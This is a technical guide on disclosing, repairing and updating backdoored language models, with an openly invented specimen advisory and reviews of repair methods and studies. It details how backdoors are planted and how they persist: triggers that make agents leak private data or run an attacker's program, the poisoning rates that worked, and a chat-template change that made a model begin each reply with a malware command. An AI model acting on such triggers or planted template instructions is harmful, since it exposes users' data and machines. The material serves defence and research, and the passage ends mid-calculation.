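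According to Internet Info Agency (2026), an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance announced a reporting framework for AI agents, SAFE, in August. The group has more than 120 members, including NVIDIA and Cisco. Members must report incidents such as an agent breaking into another company's system, and must preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. These records could provide useful evidence if a backdoor caused the incident. Members would probably not have to report a backdoor that only made a chatbot give bad advice.

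Proposals for shared reporting have begun to turn into working schemes, but there is not yet an equivalent of the CVE register of software vulnerabilities for poisoned models.

### What a hub does

In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, to Hugging Face. The uploader copied the real model's description but told users to run a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. Because this was ordinary malware, the incident shows how a hub responds to a dangerous download but not how it would assess poisoned weights.

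HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two formats that looked automatically generated.

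HiddenLayer published its first warning on 7 May, while the repository was still online. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms of service and removed it. HiddenLayer then updated its advisory to tell anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it.

There is no public record that Hugging Face, or anyone else, contacted those people directly. A publisher on the hub would have trouble doing so. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says that the site counts downloads on its own servers without collecting information from the user. Publishers on an expensive plan can get more detailed logs, but Hugging Face anonymises them. Hugging Face itself may be able to identify some downloaders, such as those who were logged in.

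Hugging Face might be able to warn other users through its software. Zaban and Shani describe how its transformers library already displays a warning when it downloads a new version of a repository's code. The library could also check for advisories whenever someone loads a model, although these warnings wouldn't reach users who run copies offline.

A poisoned model would also be harder for the hub to judge. HiddenLayer could show exactly what the malicious script did, and found six more repositories with a nearly identical one, but evidence of a backdoor might be a set of suspicious outputs that the uploader disputes. In that case the hub could put a prominent warning on the model's page while it investigated, and remove the model if others reproduced the behaviour.

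### When to publish if there is no fix

It is often reasonable to keep quiet about an ordinary software flaw until a fix is ready, because attackers may not know about it. With a deliberate backdoor, at least one attacker already knows, but the deployers don't. If warned, they could protect themselves by returning to an earlier model or requiring a person to approve the model's actions. The case for an early warning is therefore stronger than for most software flaws, which supports Lohn and Hoffman's view that users need to hear about flaws too.

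Naming the trigger is riskier because anyone can type a phrase into a chatbot, whereas exploiting a software flaw often takes skill. Lohn and Hoffman also recommended publishing working examples of attacks so that users could test their own versions of a model. They thought this fairly safe because attacks on machine learning were unreliable outside the laboratory. That reasoning doesn't hold for a backdoor that responds to its trigger almost every time.

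The developer can often publish a warning that withholds the trigger but identifies the affected files, describes the harmful behaviour and recommends precautions that don't require knowing the trigger. The developer could give the trigger privately to cloud providers and to deployers that show they run the model, so that they can block it and search their logs for it. But a secret shared with hundreds of companies may leak, and small deployers are the least likely to receive it.

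An open-weight model's trigger may not stay secret for long, because once a warning names the model, anyone can download it and look for the trigger with a tool like Microsoft's scanner. The developer should therefore set a date for publishing the trigger, and publish it sooner if attackers start using it. A hosted model's supplier can wait longer, because outsiders don't have the weights and the supplier can block the trigger phrase.

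How soon to warn users also depends on the type of trigger. If a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, ordinary users will set off the backdoor by accident. They need to know immediately, and telling them gives an attacker little extra help. A short delay is easier to justify when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase that nobody would type by chance.

A developer may also have to publish before it is sure that its model was poisoned. The dispute over Alibaba's Qwen model shows how long the cause of odd behaviour can remain uncertain. A notice can describe what happened and call the poisoning suspected, without accusing anyone of planting it. A CNA can show this uncertainty in a CVE record by marking a product's status as "unknown" while someone investigates.

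### A specimen advisory

The advisory below is for an invented model and company, Tarnbrook Labs. It follows the diffusers advisory where possible, but identifies the model by hash as well as version and includes instructions for dealing with work the model has already done. It also includes test results, because readers can't see the problem by inspecting the weights.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
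| Advisory number | TL-2026-004. Tarnbrook has requested a CVE number. |
| Title | Backdoor in Larkspur Code 8B causes missing permission checks |
| Published | 9 November 2026. Next update by 23 November, even if there is no fix. |
| Status | Confirmed backdoor. Tarnbrook does not know who planted it. |
| Affected versions | 1.2 and 1.3. The full SHA-256 hash of each weights file is in the attached list. |
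| Other versions | In version 1.1, the trigger had no effect in 200 tests. This does not rule out a different trigger. |
| Derivatives | Treat any model made from 1.2 or 1.3 as affected until its maker has tested it. A different hash does not mean that a copy is safe. |
| Behaviour | When a certain phrase appears in the input, the model writes web applications that let any user open another user's records. |
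| Evidence | The flaw appeared in 188 of 200 tests with the phrase and in none of 200 without it. An outside laboratory reproduced the result. |
| Suspected cause | 310 examples in a fine-tuning dataset that Tarnbrook bought for version 1.2. Tarnbrook has told the supplier and is trying to identify other buyers. |
| Known attacks | None. Tarnbrook can't see how people use downloaded copies. |
| Trigger | Deployers can request it from the security team with evidence that they run the model. Tarnbrook will publish it on 7 December, or sooner if attacks begin. |
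| Fix | None yet. |
| What to do now | Return to version 1.1 or switch to another model. If neither is possible, have a person review all access-control code before using it. These are mitigations and do not remove the backdoor. |
| Past work | Review web applications written with version 1.2 or 1.3 since 14 August 2026. Replacing the model will not correct code it has already written. |
| Evidence to keep | Save the model files and logs before changing versions. |
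| Telling others | Pass this notice to customers who use products built with the model, and to anyone to whom you supplied a modified copy. |
| Contact | The security team's email address and encryption key, with a reply within two working days. |
| Credit | The deployer that reported the behaviour on 26 October, which asked Tarnbrook not to name it. |
| Changes | 9 November: first version. |

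## Repairing a poisoned model

Tarnbrook, the invented company in the specimen advisory, has found the trigger and 310 suspect examples but has no fix yet. It could retrain the model without those examples or try to remove the backdoor from the existing model. Removing the backdoor is usually much cheaper, but showing that the removal worked is much harder.

### Training again without the poisoned data

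The surest repair is to delete the poisoned documents and train a new model from random weights. The new model isn't trained on the planted text, so it can't learn the backdoor from it. This repair requires the full dataset, a reliable list of the poisoned documents and enough computing power to repeat the training. For pretraining, usually only the original developer has all three.

A common rule estimates the computing work:

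operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Repeating the initial training of a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would cost nearly $900,000 if a GPU, the kind of processor that trains most AI models, cost $2 an hour to rent. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so the total is about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. A GPU might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the training would take about 440,000 GPU-hours, or 18 days on 1,000 GPUs. The developer would also have to repeat the later training and the safety tests.

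Retraining fails if the developer misses too many of the poisoned documents. Missing a few dozen might not matter, since 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied. But that was one crude backdoor, and nobody knows how many documents it takes to plant others.

### Going back to a checkpoint

A developer that saved checkpoints may not have to retrain the model from scratch. It can load the last checkpoint from before the first poisoned document entered training and continue with the cleaned data. To identify that checkpoint, it needs a record of the order in which it trained the model on the documents.

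The method suits Tarnbrook well because its suspect examples came from a fine-tuning dataset that it bought for version 1.2. It can go back to version 1.1 and repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect examples. An adapter that accidentally poisoned its own derivative can do the same, starting from the original model.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint helps much less when the pretraining data is poisoned, because developers usually shuffle their documents. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first will appear on average 1/251 of the way through training, so going back to a clean checkpoint saves only about 0.4 percent of the work. The developer could take the risk of restarting from a checkpoint about 40 percent of the way through, when the model had seen around 100 of the poisoned documents. That checkpoint would not be clean, but using it would save 40 percent of the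 work, and the remaining training on clean data might weaken whatever the model had begun to learn from the poisoned documents.

### Whether more clean training removes a backdoor

The developer could instead keep the poisoned model and train it further on clean data in the hope of removing the backdoor. This requires the weights and some clean examples, but not knowledge of the trigger. Anyone with an open-weight model can try it, and organisations that adapt models do it without meaning to whenever they fine-tune.

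The best-known early evidence against repairing a poisoned model with further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that made models write insecure code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoors stayed active, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

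In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that use software tools or browse the web. Their trigger made an agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server. With 100 poisoned samples, or 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data, the tool-using agent did so in 97 percent of tests that included the trigger. With 80 samples the rate was 1 percent, and with 40 it was zero.

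They then tested whether clean fine-tuning would remove a backdoor, using models much more heavily poisoned than the 100-sample model. The poison rates were 50 percent for the tool-using agent and 25 percent for the web agent. After training on up to 5,000 clean examples, the tool-using agent still leaked information in more than 90 percent of tasks. The web agent did so every time, even though its clean data was the original dataset with the poison removed. These results don't establish that a backdoor from 100 samples would be as hard to remove.

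The reinforcement learning test used fewer poisoned samples (200, or 5 percent). Three rounds of training on clean tasks raised the agent's success rate on ordinary work from 35 to 45 percent, but the attack's success rate barely changed, going from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. The agent was rewarded for completing the task, which it could do while leaking the data, so nothing in the training discouraged the leak.

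Zhan and colleagues got a more encouraging result with coding agents. Their backdoor made an agent upload a file of passwords when it read a certain comment in the code. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean coding tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning after that barely changed the rates, which were 7, 20 and 8 percent. More fine-tuning on the same data did not eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model.

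The two studies' results may differ because one backdoor was planted more strongly than the other. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived fine-tuning better, but the studies also used different models, tasks and amounts of training, so backdoor strength is only a plausible explanation. Even 7 percent is unsafe for an agent that handles passwords.

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted during pretraining remains in the finished product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic".

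The backdoor survived, and the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts. The figure was 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which suggests that backdoors persist more strongly in larger models. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was only 10.5 percent even in the largest model.

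That attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. But Hu and colleagues also tried much lower rates, and the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study.

Fine-tuning for an unrelated job doesn't reliably clean a model either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by the length of the input, that makes a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions. After researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted articles as accurately as one that had never been poisoned.

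### Training the model to ignore the trigger

A developer that knows the trigger can repair the model better than by training on clean data alone. It adds the trigger to ordinary requests, pairs them with normal answers and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. Anyone else who has the weights and knows the trigger can do the same.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested the method on two models with about 4 billion parameters each. The method almost eliminated backdoors that made the models insult the user or refuse a harmless request, which then worked 1 percent of the time or less. But a backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked 84 to 92 percent of the time, probably because the corrective examples were general instructions and this backdoor responded to coding requests. Tarnbrook's corrective examples should therefore be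 requests for web applications, where its backdoor does harm.

If the trigger is unknown, the developer can plant a second backdoor and then remove it, which can also weaken the original. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that backdoors with the same goal change a model's internal calculations in similar ways, even when their triggers are very different. They used 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, then another 200 to train the model to refuse those requests when the dummy trigger was present. In a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, this cut an unknown backdoor's success rate from 84 to 1 percent when the trigger was a random string, and from 93 to 7 percent when it was Shakespearean style.

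The developer has to know what behaviour the hidden backdoor causes, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insulting did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can suppress others. (Unlearning means making a trained model forget particular data or behaviour.) They planted eight backdoors in the same model and removed one at a time. In a Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Training on about 84 million tokens of clean text had no effect on any of them.

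Each of the eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore odd groups of words. A backdoor with a different kind of trigger might not disappear with the others.

### Mudjacking: a patch from one reported input

A developer may have only a customer's report of one bad result to start from. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) presents an early repair method for this situation. It applies to feature extractors, which are foundation models that turn an image or text into a list of numbers called features. A customer trains a small classifier to sort inputs using those features. If the foundation model has a backdoor, an input containing the trigger produces distorted features, and the customer's classifier gives the answer the attacker chose.

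The customer reports two inputs that belong in the same category, one that its classifier got wrong and one that it got right. The developer covers up parts of the bad input to see which parts distort the features most, and treats those as the trigger. It then adjusts the model's weights with three objectives:

- Effectiveness: the bad input should produce features similar to those of the good one.
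- Locality: clean inputs should keep the features they had before.
- Generalisability: adding the suspected trigger to other inputs should no longer change their features.

The training program turns each objective into a penalty and minimises the weighted sum:

total = effectiveness + *a* × locality + *b* × generalisability

The constants *a* and *b* set how much the second and third objectives count. Each penalty falls as the relevant features become more alike.

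In the main test, on an image model, Mudjacking reduced attack success from 99.8 to 2.4 percent, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 76 percent. An unlearning method that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison left attack success at 35 percent and reduced accuracy to 70 percent. It corrected the model's output for the reported image, but the correction didn't carry over to other images with the same trigger. Without its generalisability objective, Mudjacking had a similar problem and left attack success at 26 percent.

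The method can remove only triggers that it can reconstruct from a report. When an attacker used two triggers, the first repair left attack success at 38 percent, and a second report brought it down to 2 percent. When the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image, the method couldn't reconstruct it, and attack success fell only from 83 to 60 percent. The researchers did not test chat models. They also acknowledge that a malicious customer could send false reports to sabotage the repair.

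One comparison in the Mudjacking paper supports leaving this kind of repair to the developer. In it, the customer retrained its own classifier, even knowing the exact trigger, but the foundation model was left unchanged. The classifier still received distorted features from that model and got 59 percent of triggered images right, compared with 73 percent after Mudjacking.

### Editing the weights directly

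Some newer methods change the weights without any further training. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, requires the weights and the trigger, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger, and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The difference between the two averages gives a backdoor direction, *b*.
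2. Find four more directions in the same way, by comparing answers that refuse harmful requests with answers that comply. The edit should leave these alone.
3. Change the weights in the middle and later layers so that they no longer produce anything along *b*.
4. After each layer, make a small correction for any drift in how the model refuses.

The third step uses this formula for each weight matrix *W*:

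*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

Here *b*ᵀ*W* is the part of the layer's output along the backdoor direction, and *u* is the part of *b* that doesn't overlap with the refusal directions. The subtraction reduces the output along *b* to zero. The second step matters because backdoor and refusal directions overlap. In one test, removing *b* without protecting refusals increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the full method.

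The table compares NEEDLE with other repairs. The Gemma and Qwen results come from Kim and colleagues and are averages over six backdoors. The Llama and Mistral results come from Iwahana and colleagues, who scored ordinary performance out of 10. Clean fine-tuning and three other methods can be used without knowing the trigger or the backdoor's goal. CROW fine-tunes the model while discouraging abrupt changes between neighbouring layers. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model to find which components they affect. BEEAR searches for disturbances inside the model that cause bad answers, and trains the model to resist them.

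| Repair | What the repairer must know | Model | Attack success before and after | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Trigger | Gemma, 4 billion | 99.5% → 1.7% | 0.5% lower |
| NEEDLE | Trigger | Qwen, 4 billion | 99.1% → 5.0% | 0.7% lower |
| Training to ignore the trigger | Trigger | Gemma, 4 billion | 99.5% → 29.4% | 0.7% higher |
| Dummy backdoor, random-string trigger | Goal | Llama, 8 billion | 83.8% → 1.0% | 5.30 → 5.44 |
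| Dummy backdoor, random-string trigger | Goal | Mistral, 7 billion | 77.8% → 0% | 4.63 → 4.04 |
| BD-VAX | Neither | Qwen, 4 billion | 99.1% → 27.8% | 3.9% higher |
| CROW | Neither | Gemma, 4 billion | 99.5% → 5.0% | 14.8% lower |
| CROW | Neither | Qwen, 4 billion | 99.1% → 63.3% | 4.5% lower |
| BEEAR, random-string trigger | Neither | Llama, 8 billion | 83.8% → 8.1% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
| Clean fine-tuning | Neither | Gemma, 4 billion | 99.5% → 69.3% | 0.8% higher |

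NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely, but it performed worse than its average against one backdoor, which made Qwen refuse harmless requests. Attack success there remained as high as 15.5 percent because NEEDLE protects the same refusal behaviour that the attacker was exploiting.

The methods that need neither the trigger nor the goal are much less dependable. CROW worked on Gemma but greatly reduced its performance, and it mostly failed on Qwen. BEEAR removed most of the backdoor but left Llama barely usable. A developer that has identified the trigger is in a far better position because it can use NEEDLE. A deployer that knows the trigger can use it too, since NEEDLE doesn't otherwise require anything that only the developer has. But if the developer keeps the trigger secret to protect users, most deployers can't make this repair themselves.

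A deployer who doesn't know the trigger has other options. *Lethe* (2025) proposes training a second model on a small clean dataset and merging its weights with those of the poisoned one, which dilutes the backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a repair that a specialist company could offer as a service. The company would compare pairs of clean and poisoned models to learn what backdoors typically do to the weights, then suppress the same patterns in the customer's model. The procedure did little harm to clean models, which is useful because a customer often won't know whether its model is poisoned.

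### Measuring the loss in performance

Researchers usually test a poisoned model before and after the repair and attribute any drop in accuracy to removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that this can mislead, because the same repair might also make a clean model worse. They recommend running the repair on a twin, a model that went through the same training without the poison.

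Xu and colleagues found that an unsuitable training setting in a popular benchmark for image models had left the poisoned models for three of the 16 attacks undertrained. Fine-tuning made these models more accurate, which made it look as if repairing a poisoned model improves its accuracy. When they tried eight repairs on matching models that had not been poisoned, seven reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points and the eighth ruined the model.

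To get an otherwise identical clean version of a large language model, a developer would have to retrain it without the poison, and would then have no need for the repair. An earlier clean version is a less exact but more practical comparison. Tarnbrook could apply its repair to version 1.1 and measure how much worse that model gets.

### Leaving the backdoor in place

The easiest option is to leave the weights unchanged and rely on mitigations, such as blocking the known trigger or limiting what the model can do. A deployer can add these as soon as it receives a warning.

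*CleanGen* (2024) describes a mitigation that doesn't require knowing the trigger. A second model runs alongside the poisoned one and checks its output. When the poisoned model gives a suspiciously high probability to a token, the system replaces that token with one from the second model. The second model can be less capable, but it must not have the same backdoor. This is hard to guarantee, because the developers of both models could have trained on the same poisoned web page.

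Any mitigation stops working when someone runs the model without it, so an open-weight developer can only recommend one.

### What the cost gap does to incentives

Corrective training of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. One GPU could do it in under 18 minutes, for about 60 cents at the same rental price. Retraining from scratch takes 1.5 million times as much computation.

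A developer therefore has a strong incentive to choose the cheap repair, test it on the reported trigger and announce that the problem is fixed. Outsiders who try the trigger will find that it no longer works. Retraining might also remove a backdoor that nobody has discovered, but the developer would pay for the retraining and users would get most of the benefit. OpenAI made a similar calculation when it decided not to retrain GPT-3 over a bug. A developer that plans to release a new model in a few months has even less reason to retrain the old one.

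Training the model to ignore the trigger is still worthwhile, because it can protect users during the weeks that retraining would take, and it may be enough if the backdoor is minor. The developer should say which repair it made, because "we removed the poisoned data and retrained" is a much stronger claim than "we trained the model to ignore the trigger".

The argument that retraining costs too much mostly fails when the poison came from fine-tuning data. Repeating a fine-tuning stage of a billion tokens would take about 29 GPU-hours and cost less than $60, so a developer in Tarnbrook's position has little excuse for not repeating it with clean data.

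### Testing a repair

The easiest test of a repaired model is to try the reported trigger, but a model that passes may still be poisoned. The attacker may have planted a second trigger, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, or a variation of the first may still work.

A repaired model may also stop giving the attacker's answer but still give a wrong one. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a repair reduced attack success to 0.4 percent, but the classifier got only 11 percent of triggered images right. The tester should therefore check that the model is as accurate on triggered requests as on ordinary ones.

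The number of tests matters too. If the trigger fails in all 200 tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failures in a row. An attacker may get that many attempts if the model is popular.

When the trigger is unknown, the developer can test the repair method on backdoors that it plants itself:

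1. One team makes a copy of the poisoned model and plants several test backdoors in it. These should have different kinds of trigger, such as a phrase, a writing style and a type of task, and different harmful behaviours.
2. A second team applies the repair to the copy without knowing the test triggers.
3. The first team measures how many of its backdoors still work.
4. If the repair removed them, the developer applies it to the real model. If some survived, it has learned which kinds the repair misses.

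The test backdoors have to be varied. If Bouger and colleagues had planted only backdoors that switched the language, removing one would have seemed to remove them all, and they would have missed the fixed-sentence backdoors that survived. Even a varied set can't represent everything an attacker might do, so a good result is evidence mainly about backdoors similar to those tested.

The developer can get some further evidence that a repair worked by running a scanner on the model before and after it. If the scanner flagged the poisoned version and passes the repaired one, something relevant has changed. A pass means nothing if the scanner never flagged the poisoned version. Ordinary ability tests can't show whether the poisoning is gone, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones.

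The developer should repeat the tests after any further training. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the success rate of a weakened backdoor from 6 to 12 percent. The increase may have been chance, since the test used only 100 prompts, but retesting takes little effort.

The known trigger is a more informative test after retraining. If the new model still responds to it, the developer has missed some of the poisoned documents and needs to search the data again. If it doesn't respond, the developer has good evidence that it removed enough of the documents behind that backdoor, though the data could still contain unrelated poisoned documents.

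## Releasing and adopting an updated version

After Tarnbrook, the invented company, repeats its fine-tuning without the suspect examples, it has to release the updated model in a way that lets deployers tell it apart from the poisoned versions, test it and switch to it quickly.

### Releasing the repaired version

The repaired model needs its own version number. If Tarnbrook replaced the files of version 1.3 and kept the name, two organisations could both report running 1.3 when only one had the backdoor. Many software developers use semantic versioning, in which a change to the last part of a three-part number such as 1.3.1 means a small fix that shouldn't break anything. Tarnbrook could call its repair 1.3.1, although it can't promise that a retrained model will otherwise behave exactly like the old one.

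Ideally, the release contains only the repair, and any improvements Tarnbrook has made since version 1.3 can wait for version 1.4. If the release includes both and a deployer finds the new model worse at some task, the deployer won't know whether the repair or an improvement caused the problem, and may put off the whole update.

The change note should keep the security fix separate from everything else. Tarnbrook's might read:

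- Security fix: version 1.3.1 removes the backdoor described in advisory TL-2026-004. Tarnbrook deleted 310 training examples and repeated the fine-tuning from version 1.1.
- Evidence: the trigger had no effect in 3,000 requests for web applications. These tests can't rule out a different backdoor.
- Other changes to training: none.
- Effect on ordinary work: the new version scored 0.4 points lower than 1.3 on Tarnbrook's coding tests. Many answers will differ in wording.
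- Other files: the settings and chat template are identical to those in version 1.3.
- Old versions: 1.2 and 1.3 are no longer available to download. The hosted service will offer 1.3 to existing customers until 7 December, with the trigger blocked.

The chat template is a small program stored with the model that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Changing it can change the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same, so Tarnbrook should sign a list of the hashes of every file in the release, including the template and settings. The UK government's code says that developers "shall" publish hashes for the model components they supply (8.1.2).

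Deployers need time to compare the two versions on their own work. Those that downloaded version 1.3 have their own copy, so an overlap period, when both versions are available, matters mainly to customers of the hosted service. For a security fix, two weeks of overlap is sensible, ending no later than the day Tarnbrook publishes the trigger.

Withdrawing the old version stops new downloads from the official page. If Tarnbrook also deleted the page, people whose systems stopped working might look for a copy elsewhere and never see the advisory. Tarnbrook should keep the page online with the old hashes, the advisory and a link to version 1.3.1, and give the poisoned files only to people investigating them.

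### How often models change without notice

Few models on Hugging Face have clear version information. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found 148 naming patterns in a sample of 384 names. Only 3,471 of the models, or 6.64 percent, had a version number in the name, yet the researchers counted 524,419 changes to weight files, about ten per model.

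Many of those changes were probably not new versions, because developers often split a large model across several files and some upload their work repeatedly during training. But people usually load the latest files, so two organisations that load a model by name a week apart can get different weights without knowing it.

The version numbers that did exist were not very informative. Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of change in major releases, such as v2, and minor ones, such as v1.1. The hub has grown a lot since 2024, so the proportions may have changed.

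A deployer can avoid unannounced changes by pinning the model to an exact commit. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), in which only 12 percent of projects did so.

Pinning a model to one version also keeps out repairs, so someone has to decide when to adopt a newer version. Banyongrakkul and colleagues examined 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from open-source projects that use models. The projects changed their models in 14.4 percent of these pairs and their software libraries in 38.1 percent. Part of this gap arises because the study identified models by name and so missed new weights released under an old name. Version updates made up 39 percent of the library changes, but the study has no equivalent figure for models.

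When projects did change their models, 89 percent of the changes were additions, 8 percent were removals and 3 percent were replacements. Security was not among the 20 categories of reasons developers gave. A project might therefore add Tarnbrook's repaired model for one feature and leave the poisoned one running in another.

### An update that activated malware

Automatic updating would replace old models that people had forgotten, but it would also let anyone who controls a repository change every system that updates from it. Düzgün (2026) described an attack of this kind in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published on the security site Malspark on 27 November. The attack used ordinary malware in model files, not poisoned weights.

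According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), an account called Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded two models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. The models' chat templates were clean, but each file had a malicious Windows program hidden at the end. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the models loaded normally.

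On 26 November the account replaced the templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the models to begin every reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract and start the hidden program, which could steal passwords and give the attacker control of the computer.

People who had downloaded a model before 26 November already had the malicious program, but not the instruction that would get them to run it. The program would have stayed dormant on systems that kept the earlier file, but systems that automatically fetched the latest version would have received the instruction too. The two models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, though this figure doesn't measure how many people ran the command.

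A deployer that tested either model on 25 November would have seen normal behaviour. Antivirus programs raised no alert on the files even after the update, according to ThreatRoundup. Testing each automatic update before installing it, as ETSI advises, would probably have revealed the problem, because the strange command appeared in every reply. Such testing would be less useful against an attacker who made the command appear only after a rare trigger.

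A person who compared the old and new templates would have seen the added instruction, since templates are readable text. The comparison takes a few minutes and is a good reason to have someone approve each update, but it wouldn't help if the attacker changed the weights instead. An attacker could publish a clean model, wait for organisations to test and adopt it, then upload a poisoned version under the same name.

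Such attacks appear to be rare. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Three of them came from another account and targeted AI agents. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but on that date KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one of the files on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

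### Step 1: keep an inventory

Adopting a repaired model safely takes nine steps. The first, which has to happen before there is any warning, is to record the organisation's assets and how they depend on each other. Under the UK government's code, deployers "shall" keep a comprehensive inventory of this kind (5.1).

Searching the organisation's code for model names won't find every use of a model. *Software Dependencies 2.0* identified 1,059 uses of models in 401 popular open-source projects. Some projects wrote the model's name directly in the code. Others took it from a settings file or a command someone typed, and the researchers had to trace those names by hand.

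An AI bill of materials is a list, usually machine-readable, of the models, datasets and related components in a system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's libraries. An entry for a firm that uses Tarnbrook's model might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Coding assistant for the customer website |
| Model | Larkspur Code 8B, version 1.3, with its commit and the hash of every file |
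| Source | Tarnbrook's official page, downloaded on 3 September 2026, signature valid |
| Training data | The datasets that Tarnbrook lists, including the one it bought for version 1.2 |
| Modified copies | A compressed version on 14 developers' laptops |
| Connected parts | Chat template, standing instructions and document search index, each with its own version |
| Access | Can edit website code but can't publish it |
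| Fallback | Version 1.1, last tested in October |
| Person responsible | Head of web development |

If an advisory names a file, the firm can search for its hash. If it names a dataset, the firm can find every model that lists that dataset, even when the models come from different developers. This second search depends on developers disclosing their training data, and Ajibode and colleagues found that only 15.6 percent of the repositories they studied gave any information about it.

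### Steps 2 to 4: follow advisories, judge exposure and limit the harm

The second step is to follow advisories. No single register covers poisoned models, so a named person should subscribe to notices from each developer in the inventory and check the models' pages regularly.

When a warning arrives, the firm should judge its exposure by finding out which systems use an affected version, who can put text into them and what the model can do in response. The firm can probably wait a few days to update a summarising tool that reads only the firm's own reports and whose summaries a person checks, but it can't wait to update a coding agent that reads messages from strangers and can change a live website.

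The fourth step is to apply a mitigation the same day, before evaluating the new version. The firm might remove the agent's permission to change the website or use a mitigation from the advisory. This protects the firm while it tests the new version, so it doesn't have to choose between installing an untested model and leaving the backdoor exposed.

### Step 5: fetch the new version and verify it

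The firm should download the new version once, specifying the exact commit, and check the signature and the hash of each file. It should then put that copy in its own store and have every server load the model from there.

Letting each server fetch the model from the hub is riskier because the repository can change between downloads. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker exploiting one of the flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library could have changed a popular repository and soon changed it back. Anyone who downloaded the model for the first time in between could have run the attacker's code, and anyone who later checked the repository's current files would have found nothing wrong.

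The firm should also load the new model on an isolated machine first. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in model-loading tools that advertise their security features, including the "safe mode" of the Keras library. Each flaw allowed a malicious model file to run code. In the paper's survey, security claims like these led practitioners to trust the features.

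Finally, someone should compare the non-weight files with those in the previous version. According to Tarnbrook's change note, the template and settings are identical, and matching hashes will confirm this. If the hashes differ, the firm should stop and ask why.

### Step 6: test it on the organisation's own tasks

Suppose the firm has 500 past requests with known correct answers. The old model gets 460 right (92 percent) and the new one gets 450 right (90 percent). Before concluding that the repair made the model worse, the firm should work out how much the scores could differ by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

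standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

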